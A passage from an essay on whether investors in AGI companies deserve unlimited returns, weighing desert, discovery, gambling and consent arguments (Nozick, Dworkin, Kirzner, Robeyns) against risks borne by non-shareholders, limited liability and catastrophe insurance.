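Christman's objection applies even to someone whose judgement was excellent. To isolate the entrepreneurial role, Christman sets aside entrepreneurs' pay for managing the company and the interest on any of their own money they put in. The remainder is profit, and its size depends largely on competition. Because the size of the profit has so little to do with what the entrepreneur did, Christman concludes that entrepreneurs deserve neither their profits nor their losses. The economist Edward Nell had raised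 a similar objection to Arnold, arguing that conditions outside the entrepreneur's activity can set the rate of profit.

AGI would make this problem much worse. An investor might have judged correctly in 2021 that a particular company would build AGI. If no rival also built it, the investor might receive 60,000x. If three rivals built it a month later, competition might cut the company's profits to a hundredth, and the investor would receive about 600x for the same judgement. The difference, almost 60,000 times the stake, would come from the rivals' failure, which the investor did nothing to cause.

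Knight had made a broader form of this objection in "The Ethics of Competition" (1923). He wrote that the value of a service can range "from zero to an indefinite magnitude, according to the demand" (quoted in Coker, *Rawls and Knight*). He did not see why people who happened to be able to supply what others wanted had an ethical claim to a larger share, unless they had acquired that ability through conscientious effort. The philosopher John Rawls, who owned a heavily marked copy, later asked whether singers become less deserving when fewer people want to hear them. Knight did not think his objection discredited the economic theory of markets, which could explain what people earn without showing that they deserve it.

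Arnold could reply that prizes often depend on the competition. A runner who wins a marathon deserves the medal even if the favourite has the flu. This is true, but the organisers choose the prize. If people deserve what an institution's rules award for serving its purpose, then a company that caps returns at 100x can make 100x exactly what its successful investors deserve. Arnold could object to the cap only if it stopped money from reaching good projects, and that depends on how large a prize investors need. Olsaretti's condition about rules is meant to prevent desert from depending on them in this way. Anyone who accepts her condition will want a measure of desert that is independent of the rules, and the argument from good judgement doesn't supply one by which investors deserve 60,000x.

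The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib, rejected the view that people cannot deserve to profit from inborn talent, which Caplan thought Olsaretti relied on heavily. If that view were right, Caplan argued, a bright student would have no better claim to an A than a weak one, the fastest runner would not deserve to win the race, and an inventor could not deserve a fortune for a good idea. These examples are persuasive, but they all involve limited rewards. An A is the highest grade, and a patent usually expires after about 20 years, but a share in an AGI company could pay out for as long as the company lasts. Caplan also reported being the only one of more than a dozen libertarians at a conference on Olsaretti's book who would defend the free market on grounds of desert.

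Fair opportunity is a separate problem. American rules have reserved most shares in young private companies for institutions and people with substantial wealth or income. A teacher who foresaw in 2021 that Anthropic would succeed, and was willing to risk $5,000 on it, generally could not have bought shares. An early backer may have judged the company no better than the teacher did, but had the chance to profit. Knight thought ownership came from inheritance, luck and effort, "probably in that order of relative importance".

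The weakness is clearest with index funds, which buy an AI company because it is in the index, so neither the fund nor its owners have made any judgement about AI. Even investors who choose their own shares often do little to direct a company, and much of the judgement that makes it succeed comes from people who work there. Bruenig points out in *Desert and Capitalism Again* that foundations and sovereign wealth funds can receive capital income, and that an owner can pass the income to an heir along with the asset. An heir who received 1 percent of an AGI company would get the same dividends as the investor who had judged it worth buying.

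Some philosophers think these exceptions matter less than they seem to. Kershnar argues in *Giving Capitalists Their Due* that profits are generally deserved, and that market imperfections make the link between profit and desert less direct but still reliable. That could be true of ordinary profits, where many small errors may roughly cancel out. The argument would be much weaker for one enormous payoff that depended on when a rival finished its model.

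A trivial stake doesn't weaken this argument, since someone can judge brilliantly with $100. The limit on losses does little to weaken it either, because a wrong guess shows poor judgement however much the investor loses. But the argument holds in these cases because it is based on investors being right, and the risk they bear is incidental. Investors who did unusually good work in finding and backing a company can deserve a lot for it, but for the same reason as an adviser who did the work and put in no money.

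### Discovery and finders-keepers

The economist Israel Kirzner proposed a more ambitious argument in *Discovery, Capitalism, and Distributive Justice* (1989). It starts by distinguishing two kinds of ignorance, as the economist Charles Baird explains in FEE's *Book Review* (1990). Sometimes we know what we are missing, such as a phone number, and can look for it. At other times we don't know that there is anything to find. Searching can cure the first kind of ignorance, but the second ends only when someone is alert enough to notice the unexpected, and Kirzner calls this discovery.

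1. Before anyone notices an opportunity, it is not really available to anyone.
2. The person who discovers it therefore brings it into existence, in the sense that matters economically.
3. Someone who discovers an unowned thing and takes possession of it may justly keep it.
4. Pure profit, the gap between what a product sells for and what all its inputs cost, is the value of such a discovery.
5. So the discoverer may justly keep the pure profit.

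Candela illustrates this in *The Entrepreneurial Justice of the Market Process* with Malcom McLean, a truck driver who pioneered container shipping. Containers, ships, trucks and cranes had existed for decades. McLean saw that using them together would avoid unloading the cargo by hand between the ship and its final destination, and only afterwards acquired what he needed to do it.

Unlike the earlier arguments, the finders-keepers argument has no built-in limit. Under a finders-keepers rule, a person who finds a gold mine has as good a claim as one who finds a coin, even if the mine was much easier to spot. If someone discovered the opportunity to build AGI the way McLean discovered container shipping, that person might justly keep trillions of dollars.

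Most AI investors are not in that position. Kirzner thought pure profit was "only a small fraction" of what classical economists called capitalist profits, much of which paid for capital and other inputs. A fund that buys Anthropic shares at the market price supplies capital on terms that millions of people can see. By 2026 the possibility of AGI was already widely recognized, and several companies were deliberately spending billions of dollars to reach it, which looks more like search than discovery in Kirzner's sense. The early backers have a better case, but the founders and researchers who saw what was possible and asked them for money may have an even stronger one.

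Baird adds that, for Kirzner, every income includes some discovery, because workers and consumers also have to notice opportunities. This makes the argument fairer, but it also gives shareholders less of a special claim. An engineer who finds an unexpected way to train a model has made a discovery, as has the manager who sees how to use it. Candela answers this sort of question by arguing that companies compete for labour and capital, and that their bids show what each is worth. But bids made before anyone knew how valuable the discovery was cannot show that the remaining income belongs to the shareholders.

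The premise about creation is also too strong. If one investor had not noticed a promising AI company, another might have done so a year later. In that case, the first investor perhaps made AGI arrive a year sooner, and it is hard to see why this should earn a share of the profits for the next century. Kirzner could reply that nobody else had noticed the opportunity at the time, so the discoverer took nothing from them. That may explain why the discoverer did no wrong in going first, but not why going first should exclude everyone who would soon have noticed the opportunity too.

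Luck matters less in Kirzner's argument than in the others. He accepted that some people have more opportunities around them than others, but insisted that they still have to notice them. Of the two investors who took equal risks, the one who lost everything found nothing of value. Someone who invested a trivial sum, or who invested nothing and had nothing to lose, could keep the whole find. An index fund's owners noticed nothing, so they could not claim anything as discoverers, though they might have acquired their shares from people who could.

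Finders-keepers is the one argument that could support an unlimited reward, but the reward would be for alertness, not for bearing risk. Many people will not accept this rule for something as consequential as AGI, particularly when the "find" depends on other people's inventions and labour. Even someone who accepts it completely can't use it to show that investors deserve unlimited gains because they might have lost their money.

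The strongest case for deserving a large reward would belong to someone who put most of their savings into Anthropic when it was new, understood its prospects better than the firms that turned it down, and helped it find a direction nobody else had seen. That person might deserve a very large multiple of their investment for the risk, and more for the insight. Few shareholders come close to this description. A wealthy fund that bought at the public offering took a normal commercial risk at a price everyone could see, and probably deserves something close to a normal commercial return.

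### Musk's donation to OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft shows how bearing a cost differs from owning shares. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, when it was a nonprofit. Because this was a donation, he received no shares. He later accused OpenAI of abandoning its original purpose and sought up to $134 billion, about 3,500 times the donation. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) put the claim at $150 billion. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the case did not settle whether the underlying claims were right.

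Musk's donation to OpenAI is a useful test of the idea that bearing a financial burden is enough to earn the winnings. He gave the money away with no promise of a financial return. An investor who put in the same amount at the same time would have had some chance of getting it back with a profit. If the idea were right, the donor would have a better claim than the investor. The suit concerned OpenAI's obligations, not what people deserve for taking risks, so a win for Musk would not have shown that risk earns unlimited rewards.

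Musk would also do well on the other arguments. Backing OpenAI early showed good judgement about where AI was going, and as a co-founder Musk could claim some credit for discovering the opportunity. Microsoft invested much more money later, and by the time of the trial its stake was worth about 10.4 times its investment. At the same multiple, Musk's $38 million would have become about $395 million. One could argue for more because Musk gave earlier, or for less because $38 million was a small part of Musk's fortune, but the risk alone does not justify $134 billion.

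Defenders of Microsoft's profits will say that Musk chose to make a gift, while Microsoft negotiated for a share of the proceeds. That is a good answer, but it relies on what each party agreed to. The defenders can't also say that Microsoft deserves its gains simply for putting money at risk, because then they would have to explain why Musk's riskier contribution earned nothing.

They could say instead that donors deserve something other than money, such as gratitude, recognition, or an honest effort to use the gift as promised. Aquinas similarly distinguished repayment that a contract requires from repayment out of friendship. Repayment out of friendship depends more on the spirit in which someone did the favour than on its size, and it isn't a legal debt. On that view OpenAI might owe Musk a good deal without owing him any share of its profits. A shareholder who had put in the same $38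 million could demand a share under a contract, whether or not bearing the risk had earned it.

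## Whether agreeing to a gamble makes any payoff fair

Someone who wins a raffle did nothing to deserve the prize, but the organisers would still be wrong to keep it. Investors might similarly be entitled to an AGI windfall they don't deserve. They made a voluntary bet on valid terms and would have had to accept a loss, so on this view they may keep the gain, however large.

A lottery makes the argument easier to test. Suppose a research group sells ten million tickets at $10 each and spends the $100 million trying to build AGI, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. One ticket holder, picked at random, will receive everything the group ever earns. The group succeeds and from then on earns a tenth of the world's output. On the figures used earlier for an AGI company, the winner gets $12 trillion a year for a $10 ticket, a prize worth $120 trillion.

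In the version most favourable to the winner, everyone had the same amount of money beforehand, anyone could buy a ticket, buyers knew what the prize might become, and nobody ended up poorer than they would have been without the lottery. The outcome may still be alarming, but it is hard to name anyone the winner has wronged.

### Nozick's basketball fans

The best-known defence of this view is in the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). Nozick asked readers to imagine a distribution of wealth they consider fair, such as equal shares. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his home games. A million people attend in a season, and Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. The fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way, so Nozick saw no reason to call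 the new distribution unfair if the old one was fair.

The example supports a general rule that people are entitled to whatever they acquire by just steps from a just starting point. The rule has no upper limit, so it covers $12 trillion a year as well as $250,000. It also applies to a company's customers, who agree to pay just as the investors agreed to invest. If customers pay an AGI company trillions of dollars, each presumably prefers the service to the money.

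Nozick added that keeping wealth in a fixed pattern, such as equality, requires constant interference with people's choices. Sanchez (2011), trying to give Nozick's critics a fairer case, pointed out that this adds little on its own, because it persuades only people who already accept that free exchanges from a fair start produce a fair result, which the critics dispute. They can say that Chamberlain owns his fee subject to a tax on very large fortunes. Real shareholders already hold their shares subject to various taxes.

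The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that a fan who is happy to pay 25 cents might not want Chamberlain to have the power that comes with great wealth. Each fan decides only on their own payment, so nobody decides on the total, and children who grow up in the resulting less equal society have no say at all. The worry seems overblown for $250,000 but not for $12 trillion a year, which is more than twice what the American federal government collects.

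### Dworkin's gamblers

People who care more about equality than Nozick did can also defend the winner. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1981 that people should not be worse off than others through brute luck, such as a genetic disease, but may fairly end up unequal through option luck. Vallentyne (2002), in *Brute Luck, Option Luck, and Equality of Initial Opportunities*, quotes Dworkin's definition of option luck as "how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out". It applies only when the gambler accepted a risk that they should have anticipated and could have declined.

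Dworkin's defence depends on a fair start. Lecture notes from Pomona College describe two people who take equal resources into a casino and play the same game. One leaves with more chips, but they remain equals in the sense that matters to Dworkin because they started equal and took the same gamble. By this standard, the losers in the most favourable version of the lottery have no complaint.

Dworkin also thought that nobody would gamble if winners had to share with losers, and that people who like taking risks would then lose the life they prefer. *Egalitarianism, option luck* considers a special tax on risky activities that would compensate the unlucky participants until everyone was equally well off. The tax seems fairly reasonable for smoking or mountaineering, but it would amount to a ban on small bets. A limit on the prize would discourage people much less. If the lottery winner could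 keep only $1 trillion, a ticket would still be worth $100 on average, ten times its price, before accounting for delay and the fact that a second hundred billion dollars adds little to the first.

### Who could buy a ticket

Now suppose that only people with at least $1 million may buy a ticket. American rules on private investments have long used a similar test, requiring either $1 million, not counting the person's home, or an annual income of $200,000. The rules are supposed to protect people from losses they can't afford. But with no limit on the prize, a $10 ticket is worth $12,000 on average, so the restriction keeps poorer people out of a very good bet.

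Dworkin's defence then fails, because the excluded people never declined the gamble and missing it was brute luck. Vallentyne suggests comparing people's opportunities by their expected value, perhaps with an allowance for attitudes to risk. By that measure, each excluded person has lost a chance worth almost $12,000. That is a serious complaint, but it would not by itself justify a claim to an equal share of $120 trillion. The complaint also depends on the ticket costing less than the chance is worth. Someone barred from a bet worth exactly what it costs has lost very little. Ordinary savers therefore have more reason to resent missing an AI company's early rounds than a late one at a high price.

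Nozick doesn't require equal opportunity, and the winner's claim could survive the restriction. But he does require a just starting point, and some large fortunes began with theft or conquest. Nozick thought that past injustices needed correcting. He conceded that nobody could use his theory to condemn a particular redistribution scheme unless past injustice clearly did not justify it. This large concession applies to rich people in general, so it gives no special reason to limit what AI investors keep.

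Opening the lottery to everyone would not quite make access equal, because $10 is more than three days' income for someone living on $3 a day. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen considers someone who is burned while rescuing another person from a fire, as morality required. It would be odd to call the rescuer's loss fair merely because they chose the risk, and just as odd to tell a parent who spent their last $10 on a child's medicine that they had freely passed up the lottery.

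Lippert-Rasmussen also describes two people who can either cooperate or exploit each other. One cooperates, knowing that the other may not, and ends up worse off. The cooperator took a calculated gamble, yet the inequality still seems unjust. Similarly, if the lottery players had all agreed to buy one ticket each and the winner secretly bought a million, the winner could not defend the result by saying that the others took a chance. Nor could an investor who made a fortune backing a reckless AI company that another investor had turned down for the sake of everyone's safety.

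### What the buyers knew

Buyers in the original lottery knew the prize might be a tenth of world output. Suppose instead that the group was trying to write a better chess program, and buyers reasonably expected a prize of $1 billion at most. In a similar example from Vallentyne, Smith and Jones face the same two options and reasonably believe each is worth 60. In fact one is worth 100 and the other nothing. Smith happens to pick the good one and Jones the bad one. Vallentyne finds it strange to say that Smith is entitled to 100 after foreseeing only 60. If brute luck includes whatever people couldn't deliberately influence, then Smith's extra 40 and Jones's missing 60 are both brute luck, and sharing them equally leaves each with 50.

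By the same reasoning, the winner of the chess lottery could keep $1 billion as option luck, while the rest of the $120 trillion would be brute luck. But people who invested in AI companies fare better under this test. If a company openly aimed to build AGI, its investors could foresee an enormous payoff even if they couldn't put odds on it. OpenAI even warned its investors that it was hard to know what role money would have after AGI. Under this test, such investors have a better claim than someone who bought an index fund in 2010 and had never heard of AGI.

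Vallentyne thinks justice requires that people have equally good opportunities at the start of life. Vallentyne does not base justice on the distinction between brute and option luck, partly because most outcomes are a mixture of the two. On this view, a society may tax winnings to compensate losers if it announces the rule beforehand, and it must do so if this improves everyone's opportunities. For an ordinary raffle, collecting the money might be more trouble than it is worth. But suppose everyone on Earth holds one ticket in the AGI lottery. If the group succeeds, each person has a 1 in 8 billion chance of $12 trillion a year. An equal share would be $1,500 a year for certain, and almost anyone would prefer that. Vallentyne's view would therefore require sharing the prize, unless doing so made AGI much less likely or less productive.

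Announcing the tax after the draw would be less fair to the winner, who bought the ticket under different rules. But shareholders know that governments change taxes, so they can't reasonably have counted on today's rates lasting forever.

Some egalitarians object to the winnings even in the most favourable version of the lottery, whatever the buyers knew. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Shlomi Segall thinks unequal option luck is as unjust as unequal brute luck, because gamblers choose to gamble but are not responsible for how the gamble turns out. Someone could accept Segall's view and still let the winner keep the money, on the grounds that people are better off overall when they can gamble.

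### Contracts that events overtake

A critic of investors could argue that nobody who bought or sold shares in an AI start-up factored into the price the possibility that it would earn a tenth of world output. The contract would then not cover that outcome, and someone would have to make a new decision about who gets the money.

Courts sometimes accept arguments of this kind. In the English case *Krell v Henry* (1903), a man agreed to rent rooms in London to watch Edward VII's coronation procession. The king fell ill, the procession was postponed, and the court excused the man from paying the rest of the rent. American law can excuse a seller when an event that both sides assumed would not happen makes delivery impracticable, although a change in market prices is usually not enough. French law has gone further since 2016. If an unforeseeable change makes a contract excessively costly for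 someone who had not accepted that risk, they can ask to renegotiate it, and a judge may eventually revise or end it.

These doctrines apply poorly to shares. They protect people for whom keeping a promise has become ruinous or pointless, but a large surplus can't ruin a company that owes its shareholders only what is left over. French law also exempts dealings in securities from its rule.

Cases about mistaken value are closer. In *Sherwood v. Walker* (1887), Michigan's highest court held that a seller could cancel the sale of a cow if both sides had believed she was barren. They had agreed on about $80, but she was pregnant and worth at least $750. In *Wood v. Boynton* (1885), Wisconsin's highest court refused to undo the sale of a small stone for $1, though it turned out to be a diamond worth about $700. Neither side knew what the stone was, and the seller chose to sell it anyway. A share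 in an AI start-up is more like the stone, because both sides know its value is uncertain. The chess lottery may be closer to the cow, since everyone had a definite and mistaken belief about what was on sale.

Defenders of investors can also reply that equity is meant to include gains nobody foresaw. Shareholders are entitled to whatever remains after the company's other obligations are met, so nobody has to list the possible sources of profit in advance. This seems right about the contract, and shareholders should win if lenders or managers try to claim the windfall. The lottery's organisers must likewise hand over the prize because they promised to, but voters and people not yet born made no such promise to investors.

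### A prize that changes everyone's position

People who don't enter an ordinary lottery are unaffected by it. People who stayed out of the AGI lottery would keep their $10, but they would still live in a world where somebody else owned a tenth of output. Vallentyne imagines travellers in a storm who can stop or carry on, and who are equally likely to be struck by lightning either way. Their choice is fully informed, but a strike is still brute luck because the choice didn't affect its likelihood.

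Nozick placed a limit on property that covers some of these cases. It comes from John Locke, who thought that people could claim unowned things if they left "enough and as good" for others. In Nozick's version, someone who takes a thing out of common use must not leave others worse off without compensating them. In his example, taking a grain of sand from Coney Island stops others from using that grain but leaves them plenty more. A person may not, however, claim the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like, even if there were once many water holes and the others dried up through no fault of the owner. The limit also binds later owners and stops anyone from buying up all the water one purchase at a time. A company could therefore have acquired everything fairly and still face limits on what it could charge, which would reduce the profits of shareholders who had done nothing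 wrong.

The limit is narrow, however. Losing business to a competitor doesn't count, so a translator whom AGI puts out of work has no complaint under it. Nozick argues that a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may set the terms of sale, because everyone else can still get the chemicals. An AGI company resembles that researcher as long as rivals can buy chips and electricity. It would be more like the owner of the water hole if it bought so much of the world's energy or farmland that other people couldn't get what they needed.

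The size of the gain from AGI matters too. If AGI raised world output from $120 trillion to $150 trillion, the lottery winner would take $15 trillion and everyone else would share $135 trillion, which is more than the original $120 trillion. If output rose only to $126 trillion, everyone else would share $113.4 trillion and be worse off as a group. Output has to rise by about 11 percent for the others to break even. Many people would change their verdict on the lottery if the others ended up worse off. Nozick would first ask whether the others had lost out to competition or had lost access to things they could otherwise have used.

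Nozick's argument also affects how long the prize should last. He considered someone who finds a substance in a remote place and discovers that it treats a disease. Other people lose nothing at first, since they would not have found it. Over time, it becomes more likely that they would have, so Nozick suggested that the finder's rights might have to shrink. He thought patents should expire for the same reason, after roughly the time that independent invention would have taken. If rival laboratories were two years behind, a patent on AGI might justify two years of the lottery prize, or $24 trillion, but not a tenth of output forever. A company without a patent could keep its profits for as long as customers preferred it. But it would be unlikely to take a tenth of world output for a century unless something kept rivals out, and if the company kept them out by controlling scarce resources,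 Nozick's limit could apply.

Nozick made an exception for a water hole that survived because its owner had taken special precautions. A company might claim this exception if its AGI was the only one still running because the company had taken more care over safety.

Nozick believed that free markets would not break the rule. His baseline for comparison was very low, roughly how people would live without private ownership of natural resources, and almost everyone in a modern economy is better off than that. Critics consider this baseline far too generous to owners. The lottery winner could leave other people much poorer than they are today without pushing them below it.

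Even equal chances may not justify the positions that a lottery creates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates an objection to Vallentyne's view with a caste society that assigns babies to castes by a fair draw. Everyone starts with the same prospects, but the society hardly seems just. The AGI lottery could lead to something similar after a few generations, when the winner's heirs would own a tenth of output and nobody alive would have had the chance to buy a ticket.

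### Limits on wealth itself

So far the winner's claim has depended on how they got the money and what it did to other people. In *Having Too Much*, Robeyns (2023) argues that above a certain level it doesn't matter where the money came from. Robeyns's view, limitarianism, is that nobody should have more than they need to flourish fully. Money above that level has "zero moral weight" for its owner while other people have urgent needs. Robeyns uses €200,000 a year as an illustrative limit, and the lottery winner receives tens of millions of times as much.

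One reason for the limit is that the money could help with extreme poverty, homelessness or climate change. The other is that rich people can turn money into political power by funding politicians, buying media companies or threatening to move their business abroad. Robeyns doubts that campaign finance laws can prevent this, because so much influence works through friendships and research funding. Neither reason depends on who could buy a ticket or what they knew. A limitarian would therefore take nearly all the prize even in the most favourable version of the lottery, though Robeyns (2023) accepts in *Why Limitarianism?* that the view would demand no redistribution in a world without injustice or unmet needs, where money could not buy influence. AGI might bring enough wealth to end poverty, but someone with $12 trillion a year could still buy a great deal of influence.

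Taking everything above the limit could also leave less to share. Robeyns reports a consensus among economists that governments raise the most revenue with a top tax rate of about 70 percent. She concedes that this could undermine the case for a 100 percent rate based on urgent needs, though not the case based on political power. The problem could be worse for risky companies, because rich people supply much of the money for start-ups, and those already at the limit would have no financial reason to invest. Pension funds could replace some of that money. A fund with two million members could collect $200 billion from an AI company and pay each member $100,000 without making any of them rich by Robeyns's standard.

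Huseby (2023), in *The Limits of Limitarianism*, doubts that limitarianism adds anything to older ideas about equality and poverty. Huseby argues that if political power is the problem, inequality causes it, since a society in which everyone was equally super-rich would not have it. Suppose full flourishing takes 10 units, and one person has 5 while another has 15. Limitarianism requires only that the richer person come down to 10, whereas equality would also give the 5 surplus units to the poorer person. If everyone were already flourishing, a limitarian would have to either share the surplus equally or destroy it. *The Expressive Injustice of Being Rich* notes a related complaint that limitarianism gives no guidance where nobody is super-rich.

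Robeyns replies that limitarianism is only one part of a theory of justice and is meant for practical problems. It draws attention to the people who can best afford to pay, and who can spend heavily on politics without giving up anything they need. This is a good reply for an AGI windfall, because one can object to a single person receiving $12 trillion a year without knowing exactly how equal a society should be. Limitarianism is less useful for deciding how much an investment may return. It would let a teacher turn $10,000 into $1 million, a 100x return, but would not let a billionaire even double their money.

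## Risks borne by people who hold no shares

Investors in an AI company can lose the money they put in, but people who own no part of it can lose their jobs, their savings or, if the technology goes badly wrong, their lives. Most of them never agreed to that risk. If bearing risk gives someone a claim to the gains, it is hard to see why only shareholders should have one. Anyone who thinks bystanders have no claim needs another reason to let shareholders keep the profits, such as the contract they signed.

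### Danger without consent

The fullest version of this argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Building superintelligence carries some risk of a catastrophe that could kill everyone.
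2. The girl bears this risk as much as anyone at the company building it, though nobody asked her.
3. Fairness requires people who endanger others to compensate them.
4. So if things turn out well, the girl should get a reasonable share of the benefits.

Bostrom and colleagues say only that anyone who gives fairness some weight has a reason to want such sharing. They don't try to prove step 3. They also suggest a more general rule, the Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers would consider arranging payment for the risk of harm as well as for harm that happens. This matters most when nobody could pay afterwards, because the victims would be dead or the company would be out of money. A driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg can pay the hospital bill, but a company that caused human extinction would have nobody left to pay, so it can compensate the girl only if she comes to no harm.

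Investors make a similar argument about money they might have lost but didn't. The girl has a better case in one respect, because an investor who disliked the odds could have chosen not to invest.

But her claim is limited, as theirs is. Suppose that building AGI gives everyone a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, and that each person would accept this for $1,000. (This values a life at $1 million, less than a tenth of the figure American regulators use.) Paying 8 billion people would cost $8 trillion, or eight months' profit for a company that earned a tenth of world output. If the risk were 1 in 100 and the price rose in proportion, the total would be $80 trillion. At 1 in 50 it would be $160 trillion, more than the $120 trillion the company was worth, and many people would refuse that risk at any price.

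Defenders of shareholders can reply that the girl will benefit from AGI anyway. Bostrom and colleagues themselves warn that charging innovators for the harm they do, but ignoring the good they do for others, could create worse incentives than ignoring both. If cheap AI doctors and tutors were worth $3,000 to her, she would have a net gain of $2,000 without owning a share.

This is a good reason not to make the company pay the full $1,000 on top. But it holds only if she has already received what she was due, and she may not have. Her village may not have reliable electricity, or the company may charge as much as people there can afford. It would also be odd to count cheap AI as compensation for the girl but not for the investors, who get the same AI doctors and tutors as well as the profits.

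### A $1 trillion company and $10 trillion of harm

Many AI disasters would leave survivors who could sue, but limited liability would usually stop them from recovering more than the company had.

If an AI company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of harm and hands over everything it has, its victims still bear $9 trillion of the loss. They would probably recover less than $1 trillion, because much of the company's value reflects profits that people expected it to make, and few would still expect them after the disaster. In an American bankruptcy, lenders who hold the company's assets as security are also paid before victims.

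Now suppose the company had known that its project had a 90 percent chance of earning $1 trillion and a 10 percent chance of causing this disaster:

| | Success (90%) | Disaster (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +$1 trillion | −$1 trillion | +$0.8 trillion |
| Victims | $0 | −$9 trillion | −$0.9 trillion |
| Everyone together | +$1 trillion | −$10 trillion | −$0.1 trillion |

The project is a very good bet for shareholders but a bad one for the world. Limited liability also weakens the company's incentive to spend on safety. Preventing the disaster would save its shareholders $100 billion on average and everyone else $900 billion. If prevention cost $200 billion, a company that cared only about its shareholders' returns wouldn't pay for it.

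An insurer would have to charge at least $900 billion to cover the victims' losses. Without insurance, victims in effect provide that cover to shareholders for free. Shareholders here absorb only a tenth of the losses, though people often say they should get whatever is left in good times because they absorb the losses in bad times.

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that shareholders pay the damages a company can't cover when it commits a tort, a wrongful harm for which victims can sue. Each shareholder would pay in proportion to their holding. If a hotel fire did $200 million more damage than the hotel company could cover, someone with 5 percent of the shares would owe $10 million, even if the other owners had no money. Lenders would have no right to collect from shareholders because, unlike accident victims, they can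 negotiate in advance and charge a risky company more interest.

Critics worry that ordinary people would be afraid to buy shares. Hansmann and Kraakman thought that even a catastrophe was unlikely to cost shareholders more than about five times the company's value. At that level, someone with $5,000 of a $100,000 portfolio in the company's shares would lose $25,000. Their estimate is less reassuring for AI, because in the $10 trillion disaster the same person would lose the $5,000 and owe another $45,000, while an investor with a tenth of the company would owe $900 billion.

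Most shareholders have no control over what a company does, but Hansmann and Kraakman argue that this doesn't excuse them from paying for the harm it causes. Suppose a company worth $2 billion causes $3 billion of harm. If lack of control excuses shareholders from paying the last $1 billion, it should also excuse them from the first $2 billion, which comes out of the value of their shares.

Few large companies have gone bankrupt over such claims, but this doesn't show that victims usually get what they are due. If a $3 billion company causes an accident that does $10 billion in harm, the victims may settle for $2.5 billion and the company survives. The asbestos company Johns-Manville did go bankrupt, and by 1991 a $1.7 billion trust for its victims had run out of money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims.

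The practical problems are harder to solve. Hansmann and Kraakman would stop shareholders from escaping liability by selling their shares after an accident. Liability would fall on whoever owned the shares when victims filed their claims, or when managers first knew that claims were very likely. But owners might sell risky businesses to people with few assets before any accident happened, and courts would struggle to collect from shareholders in countries that kept limited liability. Hansmann and Kraakman concluded only that defenders of limited liability now had to justify it. AI investors who accepted unlimited liability would have a much better argument for keeping unlimited gains.

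### Insurance against catastrophe

Compulsory insurance would be less drastic but would cover much less. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage from commercial insurers, or 0.2 percent of the harm in the example. Existing policies also tend to exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

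Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, ideally through a mutual, an insurer they would own together. For disasters too large for private insurers, the government could provide cover and charge premiums that reflect the danger. These premiums would work like a tax on risk, and the money could pay for safety work.

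Trout does not think companies' inability to pay is the main reason they take too little care. The race for market share may matter more. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes limited-liability companies for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It argues that holding people liable for harm they could not practicably have prevented deters nothing, and that limited liability would encourage people to use the new companies. Courts could still hold the owners liable in many cases where a human could have prevented the harm. The paper compares limited liability to a subsidy for entrepreneurship. The comparison is fair, but accident victims pay part of this subsidy without having agreed to it.

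One could object that people in danger need safety rules and, if those fail, damages rather than shares. Shares in a company that has caused a disaster lose their value just when its victims need money. This objection is surely right for accidents that leave survivors and a company able to pay.

But someone who makes this objection should support adequate rules and insurance, and paying for them would reduce shareholders' profits. Some danger would remain even then, and no insurer can pay out after human extinction, so a share of the gains is about the only compensation anyone could offer the girl for that part of the risk.

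### Workers with skills tied to one company

Employees can also lose a lot if a company fails. Suppose an engineer has spent five years learning how one AI company trains its models and earns $400,000 a year there, but could earn only $300,000 elsewhere. If the company fails, the engineer loses $100,000 a year. Hardly any employee can spread this risk across many employers the way an investor can spread money across many companies.

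The economist Margaret Blair built a theory of the company around this kind of risk. *Ownership and Control*, Chandrasekhar's review of her book of the same name, explains that employees with such skills also receive part of what is left after a company has paid its other costs. Companies that look only at shareholders' returns may therefore close operations that are worth keeping. For example, a division might lose $10 million a year for shareholders but pay its staff $50 million more than they could earn elsewhere. Closing it would cost the staff more than it saved shareholders.

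Blair wanted directors to count both amounts. In *Ownership and Control* (1995), she also called for experiments such as worker-owned companies and directors who represent particular groups.

Chandrasekhar doubted that anyone could measure these skills or design a board that served such different interests, and noted that companies can compensate employees in other ways. Leading AI companies already do this by paying many staff partly in shares. Brookings' *Rationalizing Compensation Systems for the Twenty-First Century* recommends spreading such pay widely, because employees' investments in these skills are at risk much as shareholders' money is. That is Blair's point about risk, but the remedy is pay instead of control. A contractor with no shares may still have much to complain about, unlike an engineer with a large shareholding.

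Blair's theory gives little support to a translator whom AGI puts out of work, because the translator never built up skills for the AI company's benefit. The translator loses out through competition, and Nozick thought such losses gave nobody grounds for complaint. Any claim the translator has is closer to the girl's.

### Taxpayers at both ends

Governments often pay for research long before private investors are willing to. Lazonick and Mazzucato (2013), in *The risk-reward nexus in the innovation-inequality relationship*, give the example of Google, whose original algorithm came from work funded by the US National Science Foundation. They argue that taxpayers put money into innovation without a guaranteed return, while most people who own public shares bought them from other shareholders and so gave the company nothing. By this reasoning, people who bought new shares in Anthropic's public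 offering helped to fund the company, but people who bought them from other investors the next day did not.

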